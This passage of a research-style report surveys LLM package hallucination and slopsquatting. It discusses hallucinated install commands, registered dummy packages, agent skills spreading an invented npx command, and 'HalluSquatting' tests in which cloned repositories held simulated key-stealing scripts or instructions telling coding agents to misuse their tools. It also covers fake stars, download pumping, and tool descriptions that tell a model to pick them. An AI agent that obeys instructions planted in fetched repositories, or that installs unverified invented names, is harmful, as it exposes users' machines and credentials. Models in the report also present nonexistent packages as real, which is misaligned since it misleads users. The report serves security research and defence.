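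The correction uses a list that matches about 1,150 common import names to their packages. It removes a name from the suspected inventions if the name appears only in import statements and the list matches it to a real package. It keeps a name that also appears in an install command, because the installer would look for a package with exactly that name.

The earlier versions had also compared the names with an old copy of the registries, which lacked packages published since. For the new version, Churilov looked up each name on the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if it was missing every time. If a package did exist, Churilov checked when it first appeared, and counted its name as a hallucination only if somebody had published the package after the model named it. This happened with about 1% of the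 invented names within six months.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, these checks reduced the number of hallucinated mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Most of the other 12 were cases that Churilov could not settle. The rates of the other four models also fell by about a fifth.

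Other studies have also found that real modules can be miscounted as invented packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of package mentions in Python were invented, on average across eight models. The rate would have been 32.3% if the study had not first removed the modules that come with Python, which need no installation and so need not be on PyPI. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that over half of the apparently invented crates (Rust's packages) were real modules that the code had referred to incorrectly. A high rate from a study that skips such checks may be partly due to counting errors.

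Some of these errors probably remain in Churilov's figures, because the list of import names covers only the common ones. But the figures also leave out some invented names, because the search for install commands missed several forms, including lists of requirements and every package after the first in a `pip install` command.

### How much has changed since 2024

Churilov concludes that the newer models invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did, and that there is no longer a gap between the leading open and commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, has a rate within the range of the other four, but it is far larger than the open models in Spracklen's study. The 24.7% average for the eight models mentioned above, which include versions of Qwen and Gemma with only one or two billion parameters, suggests that small models still invent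 many packages.

The two studies shared prompts but collected package names differently, which also makes the comparison with 2024 less direct. Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list packages, whereas Churilov read names from import statements and install commands. The GPT models in the older study gave about 3.4 names per code sample, compared with roughly 0.7 per answer in the newer one. A model asked for a list may add doubtful names that it would never use in a program.

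This difference in method might also explain why the two studies disagree about which language has the higher rate of invented names. In the 2024 study, JavaScript had the higher rate for every model. In Churilov's results, Python's rate is higher by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's more varied ones. But Krishna and colleagues had already found a higher average for Python in January 2025, with models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Of the three studies, only the two that found a higher rate for Python read names from import statements. Leftover import names could account for part of the Python figure, though removing the common ones lowered each model's overall rate by less than a percentage point. Running both extraction methods on the same answers would show how much of the reversal is due to the method.

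Most models in the older study invented more names for the Stack Overflow questions, while all five newer models invented more for the prompts written from package descriptions. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, perhaps along with answers to the Stack Overflow questions. If so, their rates of invented names would be lower than on new prompts, but Churilov did not test the models on new prompts.

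### Names that all five models invent

The most useful result for an attacker may be a list of 104 package names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. An earlier version of the list had 127 names, but 26 of them came only from correct import statements.

The 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names that the models invented, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 hallucinated mentions, or 42%. Each came up 26 times on average, even though each model answered each prompt only once. This shows more clearly than the repetition test that some invented names recur across different requests. The average rate therefore understates the value of the most common names to an attacker, who could reach users of four companies' models by registering just one of them.

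Churilov suggests two reasons why different models invent the same package name. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, including tutorials and forum posts that often refer to a package by an informal name or the name of one of its modules. Models may also apply a naming pattern to a package that doesn't follow it. If either explanation is right, correcting one company's model would not stop other companies' models from producing the same name.

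Attackers can't register every shared name. Four of the JavaScript names begin with a prefix reserved for the makers of the Ember framework, so nobody else can publish under them. The security company Socket judged the other 12 to be available. PyPI's security team found that 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list could still be registered, but it did not say which. Churilov has since removed many names from that list. Over half of the 104 names differ by one character from the name of an existing package, so rules against lookalike names might block a larger proportion of them than of invented names in general.

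Apart from these shared names, the models mostly invented different ones. When Churilov compared the models in pairs, both models had invented, on average, about 22% of the names that either had invented. The overlap was largest for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, at 34%, and among the smallest for the two Claude models, at 18%, even though they come from the same company.

### When the assistant can look things up

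The models in these studies answered without searching the web or checking a package registry. In 2025, Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, compared plain models with coding agents. He gave the plain models 100 web development tasks and counted the invented packages. Most answers contained none, but answers to tasks that called for several unfamiliar libraries sometimes contained two to four.

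Testing the agents took more work, so Park ran them by hand on only the ten tasks where the plain models had done worst. Claude Code and Codex invented about half as many names as the plain models, usually no more than one or two on the difficult tasks. Cursor, which had the lookup tools described earlier, invented the fewest.

Choosing the ten worst tasks probably made the agents look better than they were, because the plain models did badly on those tasks partly by chance and would probably have done somewhat better on a second attempt. A fair comparison would rerun both groups several times on the same tasks. Still, it makes sense that looking a name up helps, since an agent can drop a package it can't find. The advantage disappears once an attacker registers the name, because the lookup then succeeds.

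### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have released newer models since Churilov's test in April 2026. One of the five models tested may also be mislabeled, because DeepSeek's service sometimes identified the model behind its V3.2 label as a later one. Comparable mention-level rates don't seem to be available yet for commercial models released after that month.

*Refusing the Impossible* (September 2026), a study of 17 models, includes examples of models accepting a nonexistent package that the user names. In one, a user in a hurry asks for help with a nonexistent npm package, and 16 of the 17 models treat it as real. DeepSeek V3.2 gave an install command, a usage example and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, described another nonexistent package as a Microsoft product. Because the user supplied the name in both cases, these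 examples don't show how often models invent packages unprompted. They do suggest that a developer who gets an invented name from one assistant can't rely on another to catch the mistake.

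## What happens when someone registers an unclaimed name

An invented package name does no harm until somebody registers it and a computer installs what they uploaded. To find out how easily this happens, researchers have registered such names themselves, uploaded empty or harmless packages, and watched for downloads. Some of the names came from models and others from faulty documentation, and the download figures alone don't show which source a name came from.

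### An empty package called huggingface-cli

The best-known test used the name `huggingface-cli`. Users typed this command to start a tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the package they had to install was called `huggingface_hub`. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado describes finding that models invented a package called `huggingface-cli`. He uploaded an empty package to PyPI under that name and counted more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months.

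He had found the name while putting thousands of "how to" questions to four models. He then took 20 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each model all of them 100 times. He reported repetition rates for invented names of 13.6% to 24.2%, depending on the model. Those rates are well below the 43% of prompts for which Spracklen and colleagues got the same name every time, but he doesn't explain how he calculated them. His post also reports a slightly higher hallucination rate for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, although some accounts swap the two.

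"Authentic" means that the count was corrected for automatic traffic. Lanyado uploaded a second package under a nonsense name that nobody would ask for, so that any downloads of it would come from scanners and other automated systems. The corrected figure is uncertain, though. Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency* quotes The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024), which gives more than 15,000 authentic downloads for the three months, half of Lanyado's number. Sources also differ on the starting date. According to The Register, Lanyado created the package in December 2023, while Willison (2024), in *1st April 2024*, writes that he published it in January.

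The name also spread beyond the models. By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project from Alibaba, included `huggingface-cli`, according to The Register. Anyone who followed them installed Lanyado's package, even without asking a model for help. Lanyado found that several other large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories.

The test shows that an unknown person can register a plausible name and have thousands of computers download the package. It is weaker evidence that AI models caused those downloads. Users type `huggingface-cli` to run the real tool, so a developer could easily guess that the package has the same name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* says it is unclear whether generated code led to the downloads. The same doubt applies to Alibaba's instructions, because whoever wrote them may have copied the command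 from a model or guessed it.

### What a download count records

A registry counts a download each time a computer fetches a package's file, whether or not anyone installs the package or runs its code. For example, a company that tests its software on a fresh machine after every change may fetch the same package dozens of times a day. Mirrors, which keep copies of a registry, and security scanners also fetch new packages as they appear.

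Eriksen (2026) estimates in *npx Confusion* that each version published on npm gets 60 to 100 of these background downloads. Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, searched npm and GitHub for commands that used `npx`, which runs a package's program and offers to download the package if the computer doesn't have it. Many of the commands named packages that did not exist. He and his colleagues registered 14 of those names in July 2025 and had registered 128 by January 2026, by which time the packages had been downloaded 121,539 times in total. If each package had only one version, background downloads would account for about 7,700 to 12,800 of these, or roughly a tenth at most.

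Three of the 128 names received 79% of the downloads. The most downloaded, `openapi-generator-cli`, had 48,356. People and scripts had been leaving the `@openapitools/` prefix off the name of a real package, `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli`. Another name appeared in 126 npm packages but had only 93 downloads, which background traffic alone could explain.

These names came from documentation and scripts, and Eriksen does not attribute them to models, so they offer a rough comparison for Lanyado's test. Names that look like the obvious way to install a real tool can attract tens of thousands of downloads without help from a language model, and `huggingface-cli` is such a name. Lanyado could use his dummy package to correct for downloads by scanners, but not for downloads by people who guessed the name. To correct for those, he would have needed a second package with an equally guessable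 name that models did not suggest.

### How react-codeshift reached 237 repositories

The same search turned up `react-codeshift`, a name that a model had probably invented. It blends the names of two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. When Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions to run it. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) traces them all to a single change to a public collection of skills on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review, and at least two of them contained instructions for agents to run `react-codeshift`.

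The rest of the spread came from people copying the skill. About 100 of the repositories were forks, which are copies of a whole project. One user had put the skill into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

Eriksen's package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is within the normal background. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. He says downloads of such packages normally fall to zero after the first day, so he attributes the later ones to agents following the skill. That is plausible, but late scanners or a curious developer could account for many of those 12 downloads. Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow", since no major project was among the 237.

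The case matters more for how the name spread than for how much traffic it drew. A model had to invent the name only once, because every agent that loaded the skill file then got the name from it. Even a newer model that never invents names could follow the skill's instruction. Measurements of how often models invent the same name again don't capture this route.

### Documentation that points to nothing

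Companies can make the same mistake in documentation they write for agents. Many websites publish a file called llms.txt, which lists the site's important pages for AI systems, with a short note on each. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them.

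In August 2026, news outlets reported that researchers at an Israeli startup had checked such files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the main results. The researchers found 8,265 files, of which 120 pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain name. Each of the 120 was on a different site, so about 2% of the domains had the error. The number with an unregistered package name may be lower, because some of the files may have pointed only to unregistered domains.

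The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed, at other Fortune 500 companies and at startups. The packages also reported which programs had started the installation. These included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

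This is stronger evidence than a download count. A mirror copies a file without running it, so each contact showed that code had executed, and the list of programs linked installations to coding agents. Lanyado and Eriksen had to infer both from download counts. But there were only a few dozen contacts, and the researchers had chosen which names to register.

The documentation was at fault here, and the models copied it correctly. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, which MalwareTips reposted, lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, and careless copying as possible reasons the documentation contained unclaimed names. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that agents treat a vendor's documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either. A lower hallucination rate would not help, since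 an agent that follows instructions faithfully will install whatever package the company's documentation specifies. The attacker only has to register the unclaimed name and doesn't need to influence the agent or edit the documentation.

### Invented repositories

Coding agents also download whole projects from GitHub, and can get those names wrong too. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call the resulting attack "adversarial HalluSquatting". The attacker works out which wrong name an assistant is likely to use for a popular project or skill, registers that name, and publishes instructions under it for the agent that downloads them.

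A GitHub address consists of an owner and a repository name. Users who ask an assistant to clone (download a copy of) a project often give only the project's name, so the model has to supply the owner. If that owner doesn't exist, anyone can open an account under that name and create the repository.

Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model and repository. The models had no web access. Ten of the repositories dated from 2025 and were on GitHub's list of trending projects. For these, the models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers on average, and in 53 of the 60 combinations of model and repository, the model never gave the right owner. For five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, the average was 0.9%. The 92.4% average is higher than the "up to 85%" that the paper's abstract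 gives for repositories.

Training data probably explains most of the gap. A model can reproduce an owner's name only if the name was in its training data, and the models got a recent repository right only when it was older than their training cutoff. Trending projects suit an attacker because they are too new for models to know and many people are asking for them at the same time. Newer models will presumably know the ten projects in the test but will have the same trouble with whatever is trending by then.

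The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of age, because the older repositories were also far better known. Each had more than 180,000 stars, while the recent ones had between about 8,000 and 51,000. Spira and colleagues did not test any old but obscure projects, which might fare badly too.

An attacker can't use every wrong address. In many answers, the invented owner name belonged to an existing GitHub account, and in others it was a placeholder such as "username". The models gave an owner name that anyone could have registered in 27% of answers about recent repositories, with rates ranging from 2.8% to 58% depending on the repository.

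### Why searching changes the result

Assistants that search the web can look up a repository's owner. In one set of tests, Cursor's command-line version cloned the correct repository in 93.4% of the runs in which it searched first, but got the address wrong in 99.1% of the runs in which it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs.

Whether the assistant searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. When told to clone a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21%. When asked to print the command for cloning it, Gemini searched in 2% of runs and Sonnet in 49%. A user would have no reason to expect such similar requests to differ so much in risk.

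Searching did not always help. One project shared its name with something else, and Gemini chose the wrong address for it in 55% of runs, even though it searched every time.

### Whole attacks on nine products

Spira and colleagues then tried the complete attack on six coding assistants. They registered the wrong address that models most often gave for one trending project and placed a repository there. The repository contained either a script that simulated stealing login keys, using fake keys on the test machine, or instructions for the agent to misuse its own tools. They ran a similar test with skills on three personal assistants, which can also run commands on the user's computer.

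| Product | Fetched the planted repository or skill | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 of 20 trials | 20–25% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | 8 to 10 of 10 | 40–100% |
| ZeroClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The ranges cover tests with different models or different planted instructions. Some coding assistants read the repository's files right after cloning it and acted on them without another prompt from the user. Others did so only after the user asked a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

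The target was favourable to an attacker. When Spira and colleagues queried six models directly, five of them gave the same wrong address for it in 76% to 87% of answers, so a single registration could catch most requests. A registration would catch fewer requests for other trending projects, because models spread their guesses for those over dozens of addresses. The researchers ran these tests on their own machines, so the results show what the products did when a user made the right request, but not how many users make it.

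### Skills and their two names

The results for skills have a different cause. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw and related assistants, gives each skill a display name for people and a separate identifier for installation. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier. Spira and colleagues made ten such requests for each of 14 skills, using OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 127 of the 140 trials, the assistant produced an identifier that nobody had registered.

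Spira and colleagues picked the 14 skills because their names were likely to cause trouble, so the 91% does not apply to ClawHub as a whole. Recency explains the failures with repositories, but popular, well-established skills can fail too. One of the skills was the second most downloaded on the marketplace, with 212,000 installs, yet OpenClaw never installed it correctly in 40 trials with four models. Of those trials, 38 produced the same unregistered identifier. Spira and colleagues trace the error to the marketplace's installation guide, which OpenClaw reads with every request and which seems to make it drop part of the name.

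Models also invent skills when nobody has named one. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that they often invent the same names. In an experiment with seven model configurations, an attacker who registered the 500 most frequent names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations. In a harmless trial, the researchers published a skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code often invented. When they repeated the request that had produced the name and then explicitly told Claude Code to install what it had recommended, it searched GitHub, found the new skill and installed it.

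These rates don't apply to ordinary packages. A PyPI name doesn't include an owner that the model has to guess, and most packages that developers ask about are more than a few weeks old. Recent models also invent package names far less often than they get the addresses of trending repositories wrong.

### How many invented names found an owner

Churilov also checked whether anyone later registered the package names that models had invented in his tests. He registered none himself. Of the 2,282 names the five models invented in April 2026, someone had registered 25 (about 1.1%) by 7 November. Where the date could be compared, the registration typically came about three months into that period.

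One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, including one whose publisher described it as a reserved name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so between 1 and 23 of the registrations were hostile. Defenders and researchers also register unclaimed names, as Lanyado and Eriksen did.

Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers because he published some by mistake. On 29 April 2026, he sent the list of names that all five models invent to PyPI's security team and to Socket. The next day, he accidentally included it in a public repository, where it stayed until 7 November. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered more of the published names than of similar unpublished ones.

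The main comparison matched published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, grouping them by frequency and length. People had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). Across all names, the shares were almost equal, at 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones.

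There is no sign that publication mattered, but the test could easily have missed a modest effect. By Churilov's calculation, the smallest increase that groups of this size could reliably detect was from 1% to about 10.5%. The interval's upper limit of 2.5 points looks more reassuring, partly because the unpublished group happened to include two registrations. Taken alone, the published group's zero registrations out of 87 are compatible with a true share of up to about 4%, several times the overall rate. The list also had little exposure, with 20 downloads of the archived copy and one outsider's copy of the repository that still contains it. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if a widely read website printed such names.

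### Names that had carried malware before

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware. Ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist. The other 13 were on npm, which had already replaced the malicious packages with its own placeholders when the models suggested the names.

He describes these as natural targets for slopsquatting, since models keep suggesting them after the malware has disappeared. That seems right for any of the PyPI names that can be registered again. It is less convincing for the 13 npm names, because npm now holds them and an attacker can't simply register them.

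The history does not show that the earlier attackers got the names from a model, either. An attacker picks a name that sounds right, and a model that invents a package does much the same, so both can arrive at the same name independently. The records also need careful reading, because some of the packages came from bug bounty researchers, who look for security flaws in return for rewards. According to OpenSourceMalware, these researchers were behind 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added between October 2024 and January 2025 to OSV, the database that Churilov used.

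### An opening that few people have used

Registering an unclaimed name looks easy and rewarding in the field tests, but Churilov's count suggests that hardly anyone does it. The results differ partly because the field researchers chose promising names. Lanyado took one that sounded like the obvious way to install a popular tool, and Eriksen took one that already appeared in more than 200 repositories. Churilov counted every invented name, and most of them are of little use to an attacker. Excluding the 104 that all five models share, the names came up fewer than two times each on average in almost 200,000 answers, so someone who registered one might wait a long time for a single victim.

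That doesn't explain why the shared names attracted so little interest, since models produced them far more often. The reason is partly that PyPI and npm refuse certain names. Lanyado found similar limits with other languages. Many of the packages that models invented for .NET began with prefixes reserved for companies such as Microsoft, and many invented addresses for Go packages were under accounts or domains that somebody already owned. Attackers may also find it easier to take over an established package.

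The low share still gives users little protection, because the attack is cheap. Churilov puts the model fees for a survey like his at about $1,160, and registering a package is free. An attacker doesn't need many names to succeed, since just three names drew most of Eriksen's downloads. It is still unknown how many installations an ordinary invented name would attract. To measure that, researchers would have to register harmless packages under a random sample of such names and have the packages report what installed them, as the llms.txt researchers did with names from documentation.

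## Whether download counts and stars change what gets chosen

If AI assistants treat download counts and GitHub stars as signs of quality, an attacker could steer them by inflating those numbers for their own package. Attackers can fake these figures cheaply. There is much less evidence that fake figures change what people or models choose, and most of it concerns people.

### Inflated download counts

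npm counts automatic fetches by mirrors and scanners as downloads, so an attacker can raise a package's count by publishing many versions. In July 2026, Tenable's *Download pumping* described how attackers did this with the package `ambar-src`. They published 428 harmless versions in two hours. Three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads, they released a version with malicious code. They published 724 versions in total, and the count reached about 50,000.

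Tenable, a security company, puts the usual gain at 100 to 150 automated downloads per version, and ReversingLabs, another security company, repeats that range. The attack gained less, about 70 downloads per version by either count (30,000 downloads over 428 versions, or 50,000 over 724). That is within Eriksen's estimate of 60 to 100 background downloads per version.

Tenable's higher range fits its own test packages better. One gained 136 downloads per version when only the version number changed, another with an install script gained 142, and a third whose script changed each time gained 158. Automated systems may have skipped some versions of `ambar-src` because so many appeared at once, but Tenable doesn't discuss the difference. The difference matters little to an attacker, who can publish more versions.

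An older way to inflate download counts is to request a package's file repeatedly. In 2021, the developer Andy Richardson used this method to give an unused package nearly a million downloads in a week. Tenable found that it still works, adding 17,000 downloads in about an hour from an office laptop. Unlike repeated requests, publishing many versions also creates a long release history, which makes the package look well maintained.

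Tenable doesn't say how many developers installed `ambar-src`, or whether the download count persuaded any of them. A test on ClawdHub, the skill marketplace since renamed ClawHub, comes closer to linking a fake count to real users. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a harmless skill there and raised its download count past 4,000. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that the marketplace didn't check whether the same person was downloading the skill repeatedly. Developers in seven countries then downloaded it. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, anyone who used the skill saw a message saying they had been harmlessly hacked.

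O'Reilly attributes these downloads to the fake count, because the marketplace displayed it and encouraged users to sort skills by popularity. He may be right, but neither report mentions a comparison skill with an accurate count. Some people would probably have downloaded his skill anyway, because he said it would help them think like Elon Musk and the assistant it was made for was getting a lot of attention at the time.

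### Bought and borrowed stars

Dealers sell GitHub stars for as little as ten cents each. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many are fake by searching GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within the same few weeks.

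The search found six million suspected fake stars. Some were on popular repositories that had probably not paid for them, since fake accounts also star well-known projects to look genuine. Removing such cases left 18,617 repositories that seemed to have run a fake star campaign. In July 2024, about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had run one. The method can't prove that any particular star is fake, but it seems to work well overall, since 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample.

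Few of these campaigns promoted packages. Only 229 of the repositories had links to registry packages, 738 in all, including 159 on PyPI and 145 on npm. The true number is probably higher because such links are optional. Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. No other package depended on 70% of the 738 packages, so the stars had not made them widely used.

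A publisher can also make a package appear to have more stars by listing somebody else's repository as the package's own. *SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects SourceRank, a score that the website Libraries.io calculates from 18 measures of a package's quality and popularity. Researchers have used SourceRank to judge the packages that ChatGPT and Copilot recommend, so an inflated score could distort studies of AI assistants.

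Libraries.io doesn't check that the repository a package links to belongs to that package, and a false link affects five of the 18 measures in the SourceRank score, including stars and contributors. SourceRank counts stars on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase adds one point. Fifty bought stars would add less than two points, whereas a link to a repository with 50,000 stars would add almost five and cost nothing. Inflating download counts would not raise the score, because SourceRank doesn't include them.

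Montaruli and colleagues looked up the scores of nearly 49,000 packages uploaded to PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. The 210 malicious packages averaged 3.5 points and the harmless ones 7.8. But 15 of the malicious packages linked to a legitimate project's repository, and these averaged 10. Those 15 also used other tricks, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

When the researchers used the score to pick out the malicious packages, their best F1 score was 14.9%. F1 combines the share of flagged packages that are malicious with the share of malicious packages that get flagged. The result is better than it sounds, because malicious packages were so rare in the sample. A check that caught half of them and wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless ones would still score about 16%.

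SourceRank achieved 94.5% on an older collection with roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages, mainly because Libraries.io takes five points off a package once the registry has removed it. By then, nobody can install the package. In the newer sample, Libraries.io had marked only 6 of the 210 malicious packages as removed five months later.

### Two experiments with real packages

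*Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) reports two randomised experiments, run in 2023, on whether inflated figures attract users. The researchers inflated the figures of some packages and compared how those packages and others fared.

The star experiment used 622 packages with public GitHub repositories that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023. The researchers chose new packages because they expected popularity to matter most when people know little else about a package. They picked 100 at random and asked people they knew to star them. For 25 of these, they also bought 50 stars per package from a dealer. The median package in the comparison group had no stars. At the median, packages starred only by acquaintances had 20 more stars than that group, and those that also received bought stars had 69 more.

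Shen and colleagues then followed downloads until October, leaving out known mirrors and other bots. They found no significant difference between the groups on any of the five dates they compared. The extra stars didn't lead to more forks, pull requests or reported issues either. The bought stars didn't last, and at a later check the median for those 25 packages had fallen to 22.

The download experiment was much larger. From a random sample of 50,000 PyPI packages, the researchers kept the 23,965 that had at least five downloads by people. They assigned 4,823 of these to the treatment group and used a script to download each one 100 times in early June 2023. This raised the group's median download count from about 20 to about 100.

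If the higher counts had attracted users, the treated packages' lead over the others should have kept growing after the script stopped. A month later, the median treated package was 75 downloads ahead, and over the following months the gap stayed between 72 and 75. The researchers estimated its growth at zero downloads a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to +0.1. At the upper limit, the typical package would have gained about 15 extra downloads by the end of October. The treated packages' repositories didn't gain more stars or contributions.

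The results for averages are far less precise, because a few very popular packages account for most downloads. The confidence interval for the average runs from 2,513 fewer downloads a day to 4,211 more, so there could still be a large effect on a small number of packages.

### What the experiments could have missed

Shen and colleagues kept the fake download and star counts small for ethical reasons, since they were altering real packages without the owners' permission. They added 100 downloads, far fewer than the 4,000 that O'Reilly added or the 30,000 that `ambar-src` had before its malicious release. A developer who ignores 100 downloads might still be impressed by 30,000. They also added few stars. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the comparison packages had an average of 53 stars but a median of zero, so a few of them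 must have had far more than the boosted packages. The researchers raised the counts only once, whereas a real campaign could keep raising them for months.

Many developers may never have seen the inflated download counts, because PyPI's package pages did not show them in 2023. A developer would have had to look them up elsewhere or notice them on a badge in the README, whereas stars are easy to see on GitHub. The download experiment is therefore weaker evidence about npm, which shows weekly downloads on each package's page.

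Both experiments also relied mainly on medians, which are good for detecting a small change across many packages but not a big change in a few. If one in fifty of the treated packages had been adopted by a large company, the median would barely have moved. An attacker may need only one such victim, and Shen and colleagues say their experiments could not have detected an effect that rare.

Records of real campaigns, collected by He and colleagues, also suggest that fake stars have a small effect. A repository that gained 1% more fake stars in one month tended to gain 0.07% more real ones the next month and 0.03% more the month after, while a 1% increase in real stars was followed by a 0.36% increase the next month. The longer-term association with fake stars was slightly negative. These associations may not be causal, because the stars were not assigned at random. For example, an inexperienced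 owner might both buy stars and neglect the project, which could explain the negative association.

Popularity figures had a clearer effect in an artificial music market that Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran in 2006. Showing people how often others had downloaded each song made the popular songs more popular. Shen and colleagues suggest that developers are harder to influence because a bad dependency can break their software, so they have reason to check the code, documentation and recent activity. Developers may also have learned that stars are easy to buy.

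### How a fake figure could reach a model

These reasons for caution may not apply to coding agents. Shen and colleagues note that when an agent chooses and installs packages with little human oversight, much of the scrutiny that might protect people is missing. Their data can't show what agents do, because coding agents that install packages were rare in 2023 and people made most of the choices.

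A fake figure can reach a model directly, through a fetched page or a lookup tool, or indirectly, through code and tutorials written by the users it attracts. The two experiments tested whether fake figures attract users, the first step of the indirect route, and small-scale fakery didn't. Larger campaigns sometimes get more attention. He and colleagues found that 78 of the 18,617 repositories had appeared on GitHub's Trending page, where people who write about software might notice them.

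Popularity could also affect the choice through sorting, even if the model never sees a number. If a marketplace or search tool lists the most downloaded options first, faking an option's download count moves it up the list, and models often favour what comes first. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave GPT-4.1 pairs of identical tools and found that it correctly used the first one in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%. An attacker might therefore gain more from the higher position than from the number itself, but none of the experiments described here tested the whole sequence from fake count to higher position to the model's choice.

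Some security experts assume that models already rely on these figures. ReversingLabs quotes Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs as saying that AI coding tools recommend packages based on popularity signals, and that inflated downloads exploit those signals. He gives no data. Models do favour popular packages, but the preference tests described earlier found this even when the prompt contained no figures.

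### Tests with tools instead of packages

The closest experiments involve tools, which are functions a model can call, for example to send an email. Choosing a tool resembles choosing a package because several may do the same job and the model usually sees only a short description of each.

Faghih and colleagues tested whether claims of popularity in those descriptions affect the choice. They took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of the tool that differed only in its name and one extra sentence claiming a certain number of users or GitHub stars. They ran each request with the tools in both orders, so that neither gained from its position, and measured how often the model used each tool correctly. The two rates needn't add up to 100%, because a model could call both tools or neither.

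GPT-4.1 used a tool with a claimed user count 25% to 29% more often than the original, and one with a claimed star count 11% to 18% more often. Claiming ten million users had about the same effect as claiming 10,000, and 100,000 stars did no better than 1,000. These claims had almost no effect on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers then tested a claim of 100,000 users on ten models with a larger set of requests:

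| Model | Used the tool with the claim | Used the original tool |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 58.8% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 40.7% | 41.3% |
| Average of all ten models | 51.8% | 43.6% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini used the tool with the claim more than twice as often as the original, while ToolACE-2-8B, another small open model, showed no preference for it. Other kinds of text had much larger effects. When the extra sentence said only that the tool was actively maintained, models used the edited version 61.8% of the time on average, against 30.5% for the original. When it praised the tool and told the model to use it, the averages were 81.8% and 7.3%. An attacker who can edit the description would therefore gain more from adding praise and an instruction to use the tool than from adding a fake number.

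These results show that a popularity claim can change a model's choice, but they don't show how a model would use real registry figures. The claims were in the tool's own description, like a claim in a README, and the model couldn't check them. In these comparisons, only one of the two tools had a number, so it is unclear whether a model would prefer 100,000 users to 1,000 if it saw both. A model comparing packages on a registry would often see figures for both. The models are also old by now, and the difference between o4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B shows that results for one model may not hold for another.

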